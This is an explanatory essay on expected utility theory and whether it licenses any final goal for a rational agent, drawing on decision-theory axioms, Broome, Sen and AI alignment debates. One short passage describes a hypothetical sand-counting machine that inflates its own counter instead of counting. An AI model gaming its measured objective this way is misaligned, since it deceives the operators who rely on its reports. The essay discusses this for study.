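# Does utility theory justify giving a rational agent any objective at all?

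## What does it mean to treat an objective as an input?

Expected utility theory is the standard account of how to choose when the results of a choice are uncertain. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave it its modern form in 1944, and economists, statisticians and computer scientists all use it. The theory starts from an agent's preferences and identifies which choices fit them, but it contains no list of things worth preferring. An agent here is anything that perceives and acts, whether a person, a firm or a program. Many people have concluded from the lack of such a list that an agent's objective is an arbitrary input, which a person or designer may choose freely and the agent then optimises. Whether the theory supports that conclusion is disputed, and the answer matters in practice to anybody who builds machines that plan.

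A planning program might have two parts. One part predicts the possible outcomes of any plan and the probability of each. The other is a blank line where an operator types what counts as a good outcome. If a hospital types "number of patients cured", the program schedules operations and orders drugs. If a second operator types "number of grains of sand counted on Boracay", an island in the Philippines, the program charters boats and hires surveyors, with no change to the part that makes predictions. The sand-counting example comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012).

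Suppose the hospital's planner must choose between two treatments for a ward of 100 patients. Treatment A cures exactly 60. Treatment B cures all 100 with probability 0.7 and nobody with probability 0.3. Each treatment is a lottery, meaning a set of possible outcomes with a probability attached to each (A has only one outcome). A preference is a ranking of one option over another, for whatever reason. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome so that preferred options have higher expected utility, which is the average of the utilities weighted by the probabilities.

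If utility is the number of cures, A has an expected utility of 60 and B has 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 0 = 70, so the planner picks B. A hospital that especially wants to avoid losing a whole ward might assign a utility of 0 to no cures, 80 to 60 cures and 100 to 100 cures. A then has an expected utility of 80 and B still has 70, so the planner picks A. The planner uses the same method in both cases, and would still use it if the outcomes were numbers of grains instead of patients cured.

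The sand-counter also seeks boats, but only to get surveyors to the beach. Counting the sand is its final goal, the thing it wants for its own sake. Instrumental rationality is skill and consistency in choosing means to the goals one already has, and by that standard the sand-counter and the hospital planner are equally rational.

In utility theory, preferences come first and the numbers summarise them. The theorems prove that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions can be described as maximising expected utility. An engineer works in the opposite direction, writing the numbers first so that the machine will act on the matching preferences. The idea of an objective as an input is part of this engineering procedure, since the theorems don't involve anyone supplying an objective.

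### Reason without ends

In *If We Succeed*, Stuart Russell (2022), a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of a widely used textbook on artificial intelligence, traces the picture back to Aristotle, who wrote that we deliberate about means and not about ends. In his account, Antoine Arnauld added uncertainty in the seventeenth century, proposing that people should maximise the expected value of the outcome. In the eighteenth century, Daniel Bernoulli replaced money with an inner quantity he called utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern later gave the theory an axiomatic basis.

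The philosophers Jacob Sparks and Ava Thomas Wright (2023), in *Human-Centered AI*, think this gets Aristotle wrong. On their reading, an Aristotelian deliberator works out which actions would constitute the end, much as a geometer works out which steps would make up a square inscribed in a circle. Just as no steps will produce an impossible figure, nobody can deliberate well in pursuit of an end that is not good. Their example is Ebenezer, who neglects everything else in his life for money and is perfectly consistent about it. Aristotle would fault him, but the economic model gives no grounds for doing so.

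It is safer to trace the idea of an objective as an input to David Hume, who held that beliefs, even beliefs about what it would be good to do, cannot move anyone to act without some desire. According to *Instrumental Rationality and the Human Dimensions*, Aristotle's followers thought full rationality included choosing ends wisely, but in the age of Hobbes and Hume it came to mean only finding the best means to any end, "wise or unwise".

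Twentieth-century economists made this a working rule. In his *Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science*, Lionel Robbins (1932) called economics "entirely neutral between ends" and gave the example of a community of pleasure-seekers whom a preacher like Savonarola converts to asceticism. The rent of vineyards falls, the rent of quarries that supply church masonry rises, and the economist keeps using the same categories. Robbins was defining the scope of economics. He left the study of ends as such to ethics and aesthetics, and this division of labour leaves open whether some ends are foolish. *Ethics and the Science of Economics* (2011) criticises even that division, finding Robbins's principles still present in most economics textbooks and arguing that an analysis of means which ignores the ends is less neutral than it looks.

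Herbert Simon, who worked on both economics and AI, used the word "inputs" for the premises that reasoning needs before it can begin. These include "a set of should's, or values to be achieved", he wrote in a passage that Spender (2024) uses as an epigraph in *Simon and Knight*. In one of Simon's examples, the goal is to find the cheapest diet that meets certain nutritional limits. Once the prices and contents of the foods are also fixed, the rational answer can be computed. In *From Substantive to Procedural Rationality*, Simon called behaviour that suits given goals "substantive rationality". Many philosophers use the phrase for nearly the opposite, a responsiveness to reasons for having some goals and not others, and their sense is the one that bears on whether an objective can be arbitrary.

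### Intelligence as success at given goals

AI researchers needed a definition of intelligence that fit machines as well as people, and most settled on success in reaching goals. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter drew the best-known version from what psychologists' definitions had in common: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) ranks it among the definitions closest to winning a consensus.

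The definition doesn't specify the goal, so Legg and Hutter had to explain how an agent would find out what its goal is. Building the goal in would tie each agent to a single task. Explaining it in words would require an agent that understands language, and even a dog understands little of it. Their solution, borrowed from animal training, is to give the agent a number at each step, the reward, which indicates how good its current situation is. The agent tries to collect as much reward as possible. In a narrow sense this goal never changes, just as a dog's goal may always be another treat, but in a broad sense the goal is whatever the environment rewards.

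A coin game illustrates how an objective can be an input to an agent. A player guesses how many heads will come up when two fair coins are tossed, and wins a dollar for a correct guess. The best guess is one head, which is right half the time. If the rule changes so that wrong guesses pay instead, the best guess becomes zero or two, each of which is wrong three times in four. An agent that learns from its rewards will switch to one of these guesses without anyone altering the agent.

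Legg and Hutter score an agent in one environment by the expected sum of its rewards there. Its intelligence combines those scores over every environment that a computer could in principle simulate, with simpler environments counting for more. An agent therefore has to do well under many different reward rules to score highly. A brilliant physician who refused to count sand would score lower, because some of those environments reward counting sand. Since interchangeable goals are built into the measure, it cannot serve as independent evidence that intelligence and goals can vary separately.

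### The standard model and Wiener's warning

Russell calls the practice that grew out of this the "standard model" of AI, in which people define the objective and the machine works out how to achieve it. A route-finder gets a cost function and a destination, and searches for the lowest-cost path. A reinforcement learning system gets a reward function, which attaches a number to each step of its behaviour, and learns to increase the total (usually with later rewards counting for less). Fields outside AI work the same way. Control theorists minimise costs, statisticians minimise losses and economists maximise welfare, which is why Russell, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, calls the model a pillar of twentieth-century technology.

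Russell thinks treating an objective as an input is a mistake. Judging people by how well they achieve their objectives makes sense because people are entitled to their own objectives. But applying the same standard to machines produces a machine that competently pursues whatever objective someone wrote down, including any errors in it. Russell would rather have machines that start out uncertain about what people want and learn it from them.

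The mathematician Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, had seen the difficulty decades earlier. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output. It may bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener was thinking of machines so fast, and actions so hard to reverse, that people would lack the information to step in. Anyone who uses such a machine, he wrote, had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one they really desire and "not merely a colorful imitation of it". He was therefore warning about a wrong purpose combined with no chance to correct it. A slow factory with an attentive owner would do little harm, because the owner could step in early.

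Some of Russell's readers doubt that anyone holds the standard model as a doctrine. No body of experts promotes it, and hardly anyone has defended it against him. Researchers find it a convenient way to talk about goals in the abstract. The usual reply is that nearly all algorithms for search, constraint satisfaction and reinforcement learning require some specification of the goal, a convention AI researchers follow without ever having had to decide on it. Research on how robots and people interact is an exception, because researchers there ran early into objectives that are hard to write down. Both sides seem right, since a convention can shape what engineers build without anyone believing in it. But the convention is also reasonable for chess, where the objective comes with the game, as Russell grants.

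The convention also fits some recent systems badly. Russell (2024), in the talk *AI: What If We Succeed?*, pointed out that large language models learn by imitating human behaviour and do not optimise a fixed, written objective. He expects them to pick up human goals and pursue them as their own, which he regards as worse than the old problem. His description best fits the imitation stage of training. Developers commonly go on to train the same models by reinforcement learning, which optimises a reward function.

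### Three claims about the sand-counter

"You can give a rational agent any objective" sounds like one statement. At least three different ones travel under it:

- The permission claim: no final goal is irrational so long as the agent's preferences obey the axioms, the consistency conditions from which the theory derives a utility function.
- The possibility claim: an agent of any intelligence could have more or less any final goal. Bostrom calls this the orthogonality thesis.
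- The design claim: building a good machine consists of writing down an objective and optimising it.

These claims are easy to confuse. When an economist takes tastes as given, she is declining to judge them. A reader may take this to mean that there is nothing to judge, which is the permission claim. An engineer may take it to mean that an agent can be given any objective, which is closer to the possibility claim, and could easily go on to think that specifying the objective is the whole job. But the claims depend on different things. Permission depends on what counts as a reason, possibility depends on what minds can exist, and the design claim depends largely on whether people can state what they want.

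If the sand-counter existed, and could forecast the tides, bargain for boats and outwit anyone who wanted the beach for something else, the possibility claim would have passed one test. A philosopher could still call the machine irrational, arguing that nothing about a number of grains gives anyone a reason to care and that a fully rational being would notice this. Bostrom leaves room for this objection, because by intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. He discusses Derek Parfit's imaginary man who cares about his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. Bostrom takes no stand on whether the man is irrational, but the man could still be highly intelligent in Bostrom's sense.

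The permission claim could also hold even if no brilliant sand-counter could exist. Bostrom notes that a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The permission claim allows that desire, provided the mind's preferences are consistent, even if the mind soon loses its intelligence. Sand-counting may be similar, in that every process that could produce such a capable planner might also leave it with other interests.

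Even if both claims are true, an operator who wants an honest census of the beach may not get one. The line he typed refers to the figure on the machine's counter, so when the machine finds that it can raise the figure without visiting the beach, it does. Such a machine is possible, and by the permission claim it is not irrational, but it is useless to the man who built it. Bostrom makes the general point in a footnote that putting a chosen goal into a machine is not necessarily easy just because that combination of goal and intelligence is logically possible.

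The design claim could be true even if the other two are false. Suppose that reason condemns counting sand for its own sake, and that no clever machine could keep doing it as a final goal. A hospital might still manage to write down exactly what it wants for its patients and build a good machine by having it optimise that. The hospital would need only one objective that is both sound and possible to state, so it would not matter that the planner could not accept counting sand as an objective.

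## What do the utility theorems prove about an agent's goals?

The permission claim refers to axioms, and the usual modern version of the theory has four. Let "A ≿ B" mean that an agent likes A at least as much as B, where A and B may each be a guaranteed outcome or a lottery. If A ≿ B and B ≿ A, the agent is indifferent between them.

- Completeness: for any A and B, either A ≿ B or B ≿ A. A commuter choosing between a bus and a taxi prefers one of them or finds them equally good.
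- Transitivity: if A ≿ B and B ≿ C, then A ≿ C. Somebody who likes tea at least as much as coffee, and coffee at least as much as milk, likes tea at least as much as milk.
- Continuity: if A ≿ B and B ≿ C, there is some probability p at which the agent is indifferent between B for certain and a lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. Many people say they would never risk their lives for $10, but they would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, which carries a tiny risk of death.
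- Independence: A ≿ B exactly when a lottery giving A with probability p and C otherwise is at least as good as one giving B with probability p and C otherwise, for any C and any p above zero. A diner who prefers soup to salad also prefers a coin toss between soup and cake to a coin toss between salad and cake, because the chance of cake is the same in both.

None of the four mentions patients, money or anything else that an agent might care about.

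Each of the axioms has critics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives a hard case for completeness, which would require an agent to be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty. In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, von Neumann and Morgenstern also had doubts about completeness, granting that a person may be unable to say either that he prefers one of two things or that they are equally good. They thought a theory without the axiom was possible, but it would need several numbers for each option instead of one, which they found less satisfactory. Whether a rational agent must obey the axioms is a separate question from what follows when an agent does obey them.

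### Building a utility function from choices

Suppose there are finitely many outcomes and an agent ranks every lottery over them, including lotteries whose prizes are other lotteries. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is that the agent's preferences satisfy the axioms if and only if some utility function u represents them, in the sense that L ≿ M exactly when EU(L) ≥ EU(M). Here EU is the expected utility of a lottery that gives outcomes x₁ to xₙ with probabilities p₁ to pₙ:

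EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

Mathematicians call a result of this kind a representation theorem.

The lotteries are needed because a ranking doesn't show how far apart the options are. Someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk might find coffee nearly as good as tea or barely better than milk. Von Neumann and Morgenstern suggested offering this person a choice between coffee and a coin toss that gives either tea or milk. Someone who chooses the coffee must see a bigger difference between milk and coffee than between coffee and tea.

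Allowing gambles with any probability, not only coin tosses, gives a full measurement of utility. By convention, the best outcome has a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. The utility of any outcome in between is the probability p at which the agent is indifferent between getting that outcome for certain and taking a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. Continuity guarantees that such a probability exists.

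The two earlier versions of the hospital planner chose differently between 60 certain cures and a 0.7 chance of curing all 100 patients. If a third hospital were indifferent between these options, its utility for 60 cures would be 0.7.

Now suppose a machine cares only about how many paperclips are in a heap. It can end up with 1,000 clips, 200 or none, and it is indifferent between getting 200 for certain and a gamble with a 0.7 chance of 1,000 and a 0.3 chance of none. Its utility for 200 clips is also 0.7.

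| | Hospital | Paperclip machine | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 100 patients cured | 1,000 clips | 1 |
| Middle | 60 patients cured | 200 clips | 0.7 |
| Worst | nobody cured | no clips | 0 |

These three numbers are enough to predict choices that neither agent has yet faced. Suppose option X gives an even chance of the best and the middle outcome, while option Y gives the best outcome with probability 0.8 and the worst with probability 0.2. The expected utility of X is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85, and that of Y is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8, so both agents should choose X.

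The axioms explain why this arithmetic works. Each agent is indifferent between the middle outcome and a 0.7 chance of the best one (with the worst otherwise), so by independence it is also indifferent to swapping one for the other inside X. After the swap, X gives the best outcome with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85 and the worst with probability 0.15. (This step assumes that the agent treats a gamble inside a gamble as one gamble with the probabilities multiplied out.) X and Y are then gambles on the same two outcomes, and X has the higher chance of the best one. With more outcomes, the same swap turns any lottery into a gamble between the best and the worst. On this scale, a lottery's expected utility is the chance of the best outcome in that gamble, which the agent would accept in exchange for the lottery.

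### What the numbers leave out

The choice of 1 and 0 for the ends of the scale was arbitrary. Multiplying all the utilities by 40 and adding 10 gives 50, 38 and 10. X now has an expected utility of 44 and Y has 42, so the agent still prefers X. In general, if u represents an agent's preferences, so does any function a × u + b with a greater than zero, and no other function does. Mathematicians call this being unique up to a positive linear transformation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) compares it to converting a temperature from Celsius to Fahrenheit by multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32.

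Squaring the numbers, by contrast, gives 1, 0.49 and 0. This keeps the three outcomes in the same order, but X now comes to 0.745 and loses to Y. So the utilities represent the relative sizes of the steps between outcomes as well as their order. For both agents, the step from worst to middle is seven-thirds the size of the step from middle to best on every permitted scale.

Utilities don't measure how good anything is. The scale has no natural zero, so it makes no sense to call 60 cures "70% as good" as 100 cures. It also makes no sense to compare the hospital's 1 with the machine's 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on decision theory describes two people with identical preferences over holidays in Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff. Their utilities match because their preferences do, yet the options might range from living hell to a dream come true for one person and from bad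 to quite bad for the other. Von Neumann and Morgenstern also stressed that they were measuring one person's preferences at a time and had found no basis for comparing people.

The matching numbers imply only that the hospital and the paperclip machine share a structure. Someone who saw just the last column of the table could not tell which agent was which.

Now suppose all the hospital's preferences are reversed, so that it most wants nobody to recover. The reversed preferences still satisfy the four axioms, with utilities of 1 for no cures, 0.3 for 60 cures and 0 for 100.

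An agent's utilities may also not be enough to identify its final goal. Suppose two hospitals both assign utilities of 1, 0.7 and 0 to the outcomes in the table. One wants its patients to be well for their own sake, while the other wants a bonus that the government pays for cures. An observer could tell them apart by their preferences only by adding further outcomes, such as 60 cures with no bonus. A utility function covers everything an agent ranks, but it doesn't distinguish what the agent wants as an end from what it wants as a means.

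### Utility as a summary and as an instruction

The theorems derive utilities from an agent's preferences. The hospital may prefer 60 certain cures to a 0.6 chance of 100 because its managers dread losing a whole ward. Saying that 60 cures have a utility of 0.7, which is greater than 0.6, is a poor explanation, because the 0.7 was derived from the hospital's willingness to gamble. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, expected utility theory lacks the concepts to describe an agent's reasons for its preferences.

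Von Neumann and Morgenstern wrote that they had practically defined numerical utility as "that thing for which the calculus of mathematical expectations is legitimate". They showed that if preferences are orderly enough, there is always some quantity to average, but not that people feel quantities of satisfaction and average them.

Philosophers and economists disagree about whether utility is more than a convenient way to represent preferences. Formalists, whose view is common among economists, think it is not. Psychological realists such as the economist Maurice Allais think it measures something real, perhaps the strength of a desire. The theorem is compatible with both views. A planner that looked up every choice in an enormous printed table could satisfy all four axioms without containing a utility function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* grant that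 the derived functions need not match an agent's actual beliefs and desires, and that a different formula might fit its psychology better. They still favour the realist reading as the best explanation of the preferences. That seems reasonable for many agents, but it would not support the permission claim, because a machine's strong desire for paperclips might explain why it makes them but would not give anyone a reason to want them.

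AI engineers usually start from utilities and probabilities. *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems* calls versions of decision theory that do this "naive", and contrasts them with the standard version, which constructs both from rational preferences. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe a widespread assumption that rational agency consists in maximising expected utility and that people should design AI systems to that standard.

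An engineer who works this way can rely on the easier half of the theorem, which says that any agent that maximises the expected value of some function of outcomes has preferences that satisfy the four axioms. The function can reward cures or paperclips, or penalise either, and a machine that really does maximise its expected value will have consistent preferences.

But a function that someone writes down can misstate the preferences it is meant to represent. Suppose an engineer building a planner for the indifferent hospital sets utility equal to the fraction of patients cured. This gives 60 cures a utility of 0.6 instead of 0.7. The machine will then give up 60 certain cures for a treatment that has a 0.65 chance of curing everybody and otherwise cures nobody. The hospital would have refused that treatment. The machine's behaviour violates no axiom, and its utility function represents its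 own preferences exactly, but those preferences differ from the hospital's. A function constructed from the hospital's choices could not contain this error.

Some AI methods combine the two directions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, which developers use to train chatbots, people compare a system's answers. The developers infer a reward function from these comparisons, then train the system to score well on it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that this assumes a reward or utility function models people's preferences well. The theorem cannot support that assumption for people who violate the axioms.

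### When nobody supplies the probabilities

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries come with known probabilities, like those of a roulette wheel. A mountaineer deciding whether to attempt a summit doesn't know the probabilities. She may have weather statistics, but she has to judge for herself how well they apply to that day.

The statistician Leonard Savage extended the theory to her situation in 1954. His agent ranks acts, each of which assigns an outcome to every possible state of the world. Going for a stroll without an umbrella, for example, gives a comfortable walk if it stays dry and a miserable one if it rains. If the agent's preferences over acts satisfy Savage's axioms, they determine a unique probability function and a utility function that is again unique up to a positive linear transformation, and the agent ranks acts by expected utility. We can infer probabilities from preferences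 between bets. If someone could win the same prize by betting on heads or on tails and would rather bet on heads, they presumably think heads more likely.

To get this result, Savage requires his agent to rank every possible pairing of states with outcomes, including nonsensical ones, such as an act that results in "drinking lemonade in hot weather" when the weather is cold. His theory also works properly only when the agent's acts don't change the probabilities of the states. A smoker deciding whether to quit would naturally think of the possible states as different lifespans, but quitting affects how likely those are.

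The philosopher Richard Jeffrey avoided both problems by having agents rank propositions, including ones about their own actions. The desirability of "I keep smoking" is the average desirability of the ways it could turn out, weighted by how likely each is if the smoker keeps smoking. The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved the representation theorem for this theory in the 1960s. It determines an agent's probabilities less fully than Savage's theorem does, since the same preferences can fit two probability functions that disagree even about which of two events is more likely.

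These theorems change little about which goals an agent can have. They let us derive beliefs as well as desires from preferences, and they cover more realistic choices. A mountaineer who wants to reach the summit and one who wants to count every snowflake on the way up could each satisfy either set of axioms.

### The premise that no theorem supplies

It is tempting to go straight from the absence of any goal in the axioms to the permission claim. Written out in full, the argument has an extra step:

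1. The axioms do not restrict what an agent may want for its own sake.
2. An agent whose preferences satisfy the axioms has met every requirement that rationality places on its preferences.
3. Therefore no final goal is irrational so long as the agent's preferences satisfy the axioms.

The reversed hospital case supports step 1, but how far that step holds depends on how finely one may describe the outcomes. The conclusion also needs step 2, which is not part of any representation theorem. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences satisfying certain conditions have a certain numerical form, and their proof doesn't need the word "rational".

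Another reference article, also called *Decision Theory*, divides the usual case for expected utility into three parts. Theorists impose axioms on preferences, argue that these axioms are requirements of rationality, and prove that any preferences satisfying them have a matching utility and probability function. Rationality enters in the second part, which is a philosophical argument and gets no support from the mathematical proof.

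Even if that philosophical argument succeeded completely, it would show only that an agent who breaks an axiom is irrational. That would not establish step 2, which requires the converse, that an agent who keeps all the axioms has no other rational failing. Similarly, anyone who runs red lights is a bad driver, but someone who stops at every red light may still drive badly in other ways.

The way theorists choose their axioms gives a further reason for doubt. Von Neumann and Morgenstern wrote that "a choice of axioms is not a purely objective task", since one normally chooses them so that particular theorems will follow. They also wanted axioms that were few, simple and intuitively clear. These are sensible aims for a mathematical theory, but nobody following them would be trying to list every requirement of reason. Some axioms aren't even plausible as requirements. Jeffrey defended one of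 his by saying that "the axiom is there because we need it". Savage assumed that the agent is not indifferent between all acts, because otherwise its preferences would carry no information about its beliefs.

A comparison with beliefs may be the most persuasive argument against taking the theorems to justify any goal at all. Savage's axioms require an agent's beliefs to fit together as probabilities do, but they leave the content of those beliefs almost entirely open. A hospital planner could assign a probability of 0.99 to the hypothesis that tap water cures pneumonia, choose treatments accordingly and satisfy every axiom. Most people would still call this belief unreasonable if the planner had read the medical evidence. A few strict subjectivists about probability might disagree, but they would need an argument about evidence, which Savage's theorem doesn't contain. The Stanford Encyclopedia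 of Philosophy treats goals and beliefs alike, describing decision theory as a minimal account of rationality that sets aside questions about "appropriate desires and reasonable beliefs".

A defender of the permission claim can reply that the parallel fails. Evidence can count against a belief because beliefs are supposed to fit the facts, but a desire has no facts to fit. On this view, consistency is the only possible rational requirement on desires, and step 2 is true. This reply is close to Hume's position and may be correct, but it is a theory about desires that the representation theorems neither support nor weaken.

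Critics of the permission claim also need a premise that the mathematics does not supply. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that obeying utility theory is not sufficient for rational agency, because the theory does not specify which preferences are acceptable. That follows only if there are reasons for preferring some things to others that a rational agent ought to recognise, and a theorem that omits such reasons is no evidence that they exist.

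Formal theory could include limits on which preferences are legitimate. Franz Dietrich and Christian List have proposed a framework in which an agent's preferences depend on the properties it notices in each option, which allows a theorist to specify the properties that may legitimately count. For example, a hospital might be allowed to rank outcomes by how many patients recover but not by the patients' surnames. Some consistent preferences would then be illegitimate, but someone would still have to defend the list of properties.

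## Do the axioms rule anything out without judging goals?

Under the permission claim, an agent may have any final goal but is still irrational if its preferences break the axioms. This restriction means little if no agent can break them. Whether any agent can depends on when two outcomes count as the same, which the axioms leave open. The philosopher John Broome based an argument on this gap in *Weighing Goods* (1991) and *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993).

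Broome's example is a man called Maurice. Between staying at home and visiting Rome, Maurice picks home, because cities bore him. Between Rome and mountaineering he picks Rome, because mountaineering frightens him. Between home and mountaineering he picks mountaineering, because he thinks it would be cowardly to stay at home. (Choosing Rome over the mountains seems cultured to him, so cowardice doesn't come into it.) If "A ≻ B" means that an agent strictly prefers A to B, his preferences run in a circle:

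home ≻ Rome ≻ mountains ≻ home

By transitivity, Maurice should prefer home to the mountains. He doesn't, so he seems irrational. Yet he has an intelligible reason for each choice.

### How the cycle disappears

Maurice's defenders can say that "home" covers two different things. If the alternative was Rome, he gets a quiet time at home. If the alternative was mountaineering, he gets a quiet time at home and the knowledge that he was a coward. So they replace "home" with two outcomes, "home, with no mountains on offer" and "home, having refused the mountains", and go through his choices again:

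1. He prefers home, with no mountains on offer, to Rome.
2. He prefers Rome to the mountains.
3. He prefers the mountains to home, having refused the mountains.

Put in order, these give:

home, with no mountains on offer ≻ Rome ≻ mountains ≻ home, having refused the mountains

No outcome appears twice, so the preferences are not circular. Utilities of 3, 2, 1 and 0 would represent the ranking. Only the description of Maurice's behaviour has changed, not the behaviour itself.

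But any preference cycle of the form A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A disappears once the description of A includes what else was on offer, even if the preferences seem irrational. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, describes an investor called Herb who wants only a high return on his shares. Herb prefers Fiat to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he hates the idea of buying Fiat when Volkswagen is the alternative but likes it when Renault is. Few people would call this rational. But if "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen" are separate outcomes, Herb ranks the first at the top and the second at the bottom, and his preferences are transitive.

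### Broome's dilemma

So if people may split outcomes without limit, no pattern of choices violates transitivity. Broome considers two ways to prevent this. One is to count outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. The other is to let people split outcomes as they like, but require them to be indifferent between the parts unless the difference makes a preference rational.

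Herb's preferences would be irrational under either rule. If the alternatives on offer give no reason to prefer one Fiat share to another, his two Fiat outcomes are either the same outcome or two outcomes between which he must be indifferent. Either way, he can't rationally rank one above Renault and the other below Volkswagen.

But both rules exclude a preference as irrational because of a judgement about which differences are worth caring about, not because it conflicts with Herb's other preferences. Broome aims the argument at the "moderate Humean", who thinks that only combinations of preferences can be irrational, never a single preference by itself. This view is very close to the permission claim. An "extreme Humean" thinks that any combination is rational too. *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou, 2018) quotes Broome's conclusion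 that the moderate Humean "must either become extreme or cease to be a Humean".

Broome would distinguish outcomes by their goodness. If staying at home really is cowardly when the mountains are on offer, that makes it a worse outcome, and Maurice may treat it as a separate one. Filipović doubts that this standard can settle harder cases. Suppose Maurice isn't worried about cowardice but knows that at home he would watch a documentary about mountains, and would feel silly doing so after refusing to climb one. To decide whether feeling silly makes staying at home a worse outcome, we would already need to know whether it is reasonable for Maurice to care about this feeling. If it is, we would need a reason not to allow Herb his hatred of buying a Fiat when he could have had a Volkswagen.

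This is a problem for Broome's positive proposal, but it doesn't save the moderate Humean's position. The dilemma requires only that any line between permitted and forbidden splits involves a judgement about what to care about, even if nobody can say exactly where the line should go. But that judgement may be small. A rule that forbade Herb to care about the other shares on the list would not rule out the final goal of counting grains of sand. Broome's argument threatens the principle that every final goal is rationally permissible, but it would take a further argument to show that any particular goal people worry about is impermissible.

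### Sen's polite guest

The economist Amartya Sen raised a related problem about choices. Suppose a host offers a guest two pieces of fruit and will eat whichever one she leaves. The guest takes a large apple over an orange, and an orange over a small apple. But when the choice is between the two apples, she politely takes the small one. Her choices form a circle, but there is nothing wrong with her reasoning.

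In another of Sen's examples, a guest takes the smaller of two slices of cake. When the host adds a third slice, larger than both, she takes the middle one, which she has just refused. This violates a common condition on consistent choice, that adding an option should not make someone switch between the options that were already there. But she may want as much cake as she can get without taking the largest slice.

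Sen (1993) concludes in *Internal Consistency of Choice* that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms. Some critics reply that the inconsistency disappears when the options are properly described, for example as "the largest slice" and "the second largest". This seems right, but it concedes most of Sen's point, since an observer needs to know about the guest's manners to tell which description is proper.

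Sen's conclusion is weaker than Broome's. To see that the guest is consistent, we need to know that she cares about politeness, but we don't need to decide whether politeness is worth caring about. This difference matters because the permission claim is compatible with learning an agent's goals to check its preferences against them, but not with rejecting some of those goals as irrational.

### A utility function for doing nothing

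The same problem arose in AI research. Some researchers had argued that a highly capable AI system would avoid choices that let others exploit it, and would therefore act as if it maximised expected utility. They concluded that it would pursue goals in the world, perhaps dangerous ones. In 2018 the researcher Rohin Shah objected to this last step. He pointed out that any behaviour maximises the expected value of some utility function, so we cannot tell whether a system pursues goals from the fact that it maximises one.

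Suppose a cleaning robot can either move or stay still in each of three successive minutes, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible histories. A robot that never moves is a perfect maximiser of the utility function that assigns 1 to the history "still, still, still" and 0 to the other seven.

Chance events make little difference. If a cat might walk through the room, we can assign a utility of 1 to every history in which the robot stays still throughout, with or without the cat, and 0 to the rest. For an agent with more complicated habits, we assign 1 to every history in which each action is the one the agent would have taken at that point, and 0 to the rest. The agent then gets an expected utility of 1, the highest possible. Since it maximises the expected value of this function, its preferences, as the function represents them, satisfy all four axioms.

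This construction splits outcomes as finely as possible. Maurice's defenders added one fact about what he had refused, whereas a complete history includes everything that ever happens. In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, Richard Ngo (2019) gives the example of an agent that pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return. If outcomes are cities, the agent has spent $150 to end up where it began, but if they are whole histories, it may just like travelling in circles. Ngo notes that no theorem requires an agent to care about momentary states of the world rather than histories.

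Under the construction, the axioms still rule out some preferences. An agent could rank three complete histories in a circle, which would violate transitivity, and complete histories can't be split into finer outcomes to remove the violation. But nobody could discover it from the agent's behaviour, because only one history ever happens. The axioms therefore no longer constrain observed choices.

It also leaves the theory with little predictive use. Someone who has to watch the robot before writing down its utility function can't use the function to predict what the robot will do. For this reason, Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, treats whether knowing that advanced systems maximise expected utility would help anyone forecast their actions as a separate question. Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues against Shah that a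 tendency towards coherence still pushes systems towards pursuing goals. Her claim is about how systems are likely to change, so it could be true even though coherence doesn't logically require goals.

### Piper's charge

The philosopher Adrian Piper makes a broader criticism in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*. She argues that utility maximisation, taken as a universal principle of rational action, is either vacuous or inconsistent.

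Piper's case that utility theory is vacuous includes a man who has put all his ends in order and then pursues one that conflicts with that order. A utility theorist would like to call him irrational, but his behaviour is also evidence that he has reordered his ends. Piper observes that this evidence is conclusive for economists who infer preferences from choices, so on their view he can't fail to maximise utility. This is like Broome's problem, except that the preferences change over time and the outcomes stay the same. Ngo similarly observes about AI that no coherence theorem requires an agent to keep the same utility function from one moment to the next.

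A theorist could try to avoid vacuity by treating maximising utility as an end that people really adopt and might fail to serve. Piper thinks this leads to inconsistency. Pursuing any ordinary end means sacrificing others, and a utility maximiser must be willing to give it up if the sacrifice is too great. But if maximising utility is a universal requirement, nobody may give it up. It would have to rank above all the agent's other ends while being exempt from the comparison that produces the ranking. Piper concludes in the chapter *The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality* that the principle of maximising utility is consistent only if it is vacuous or applies to a limited range of cases.

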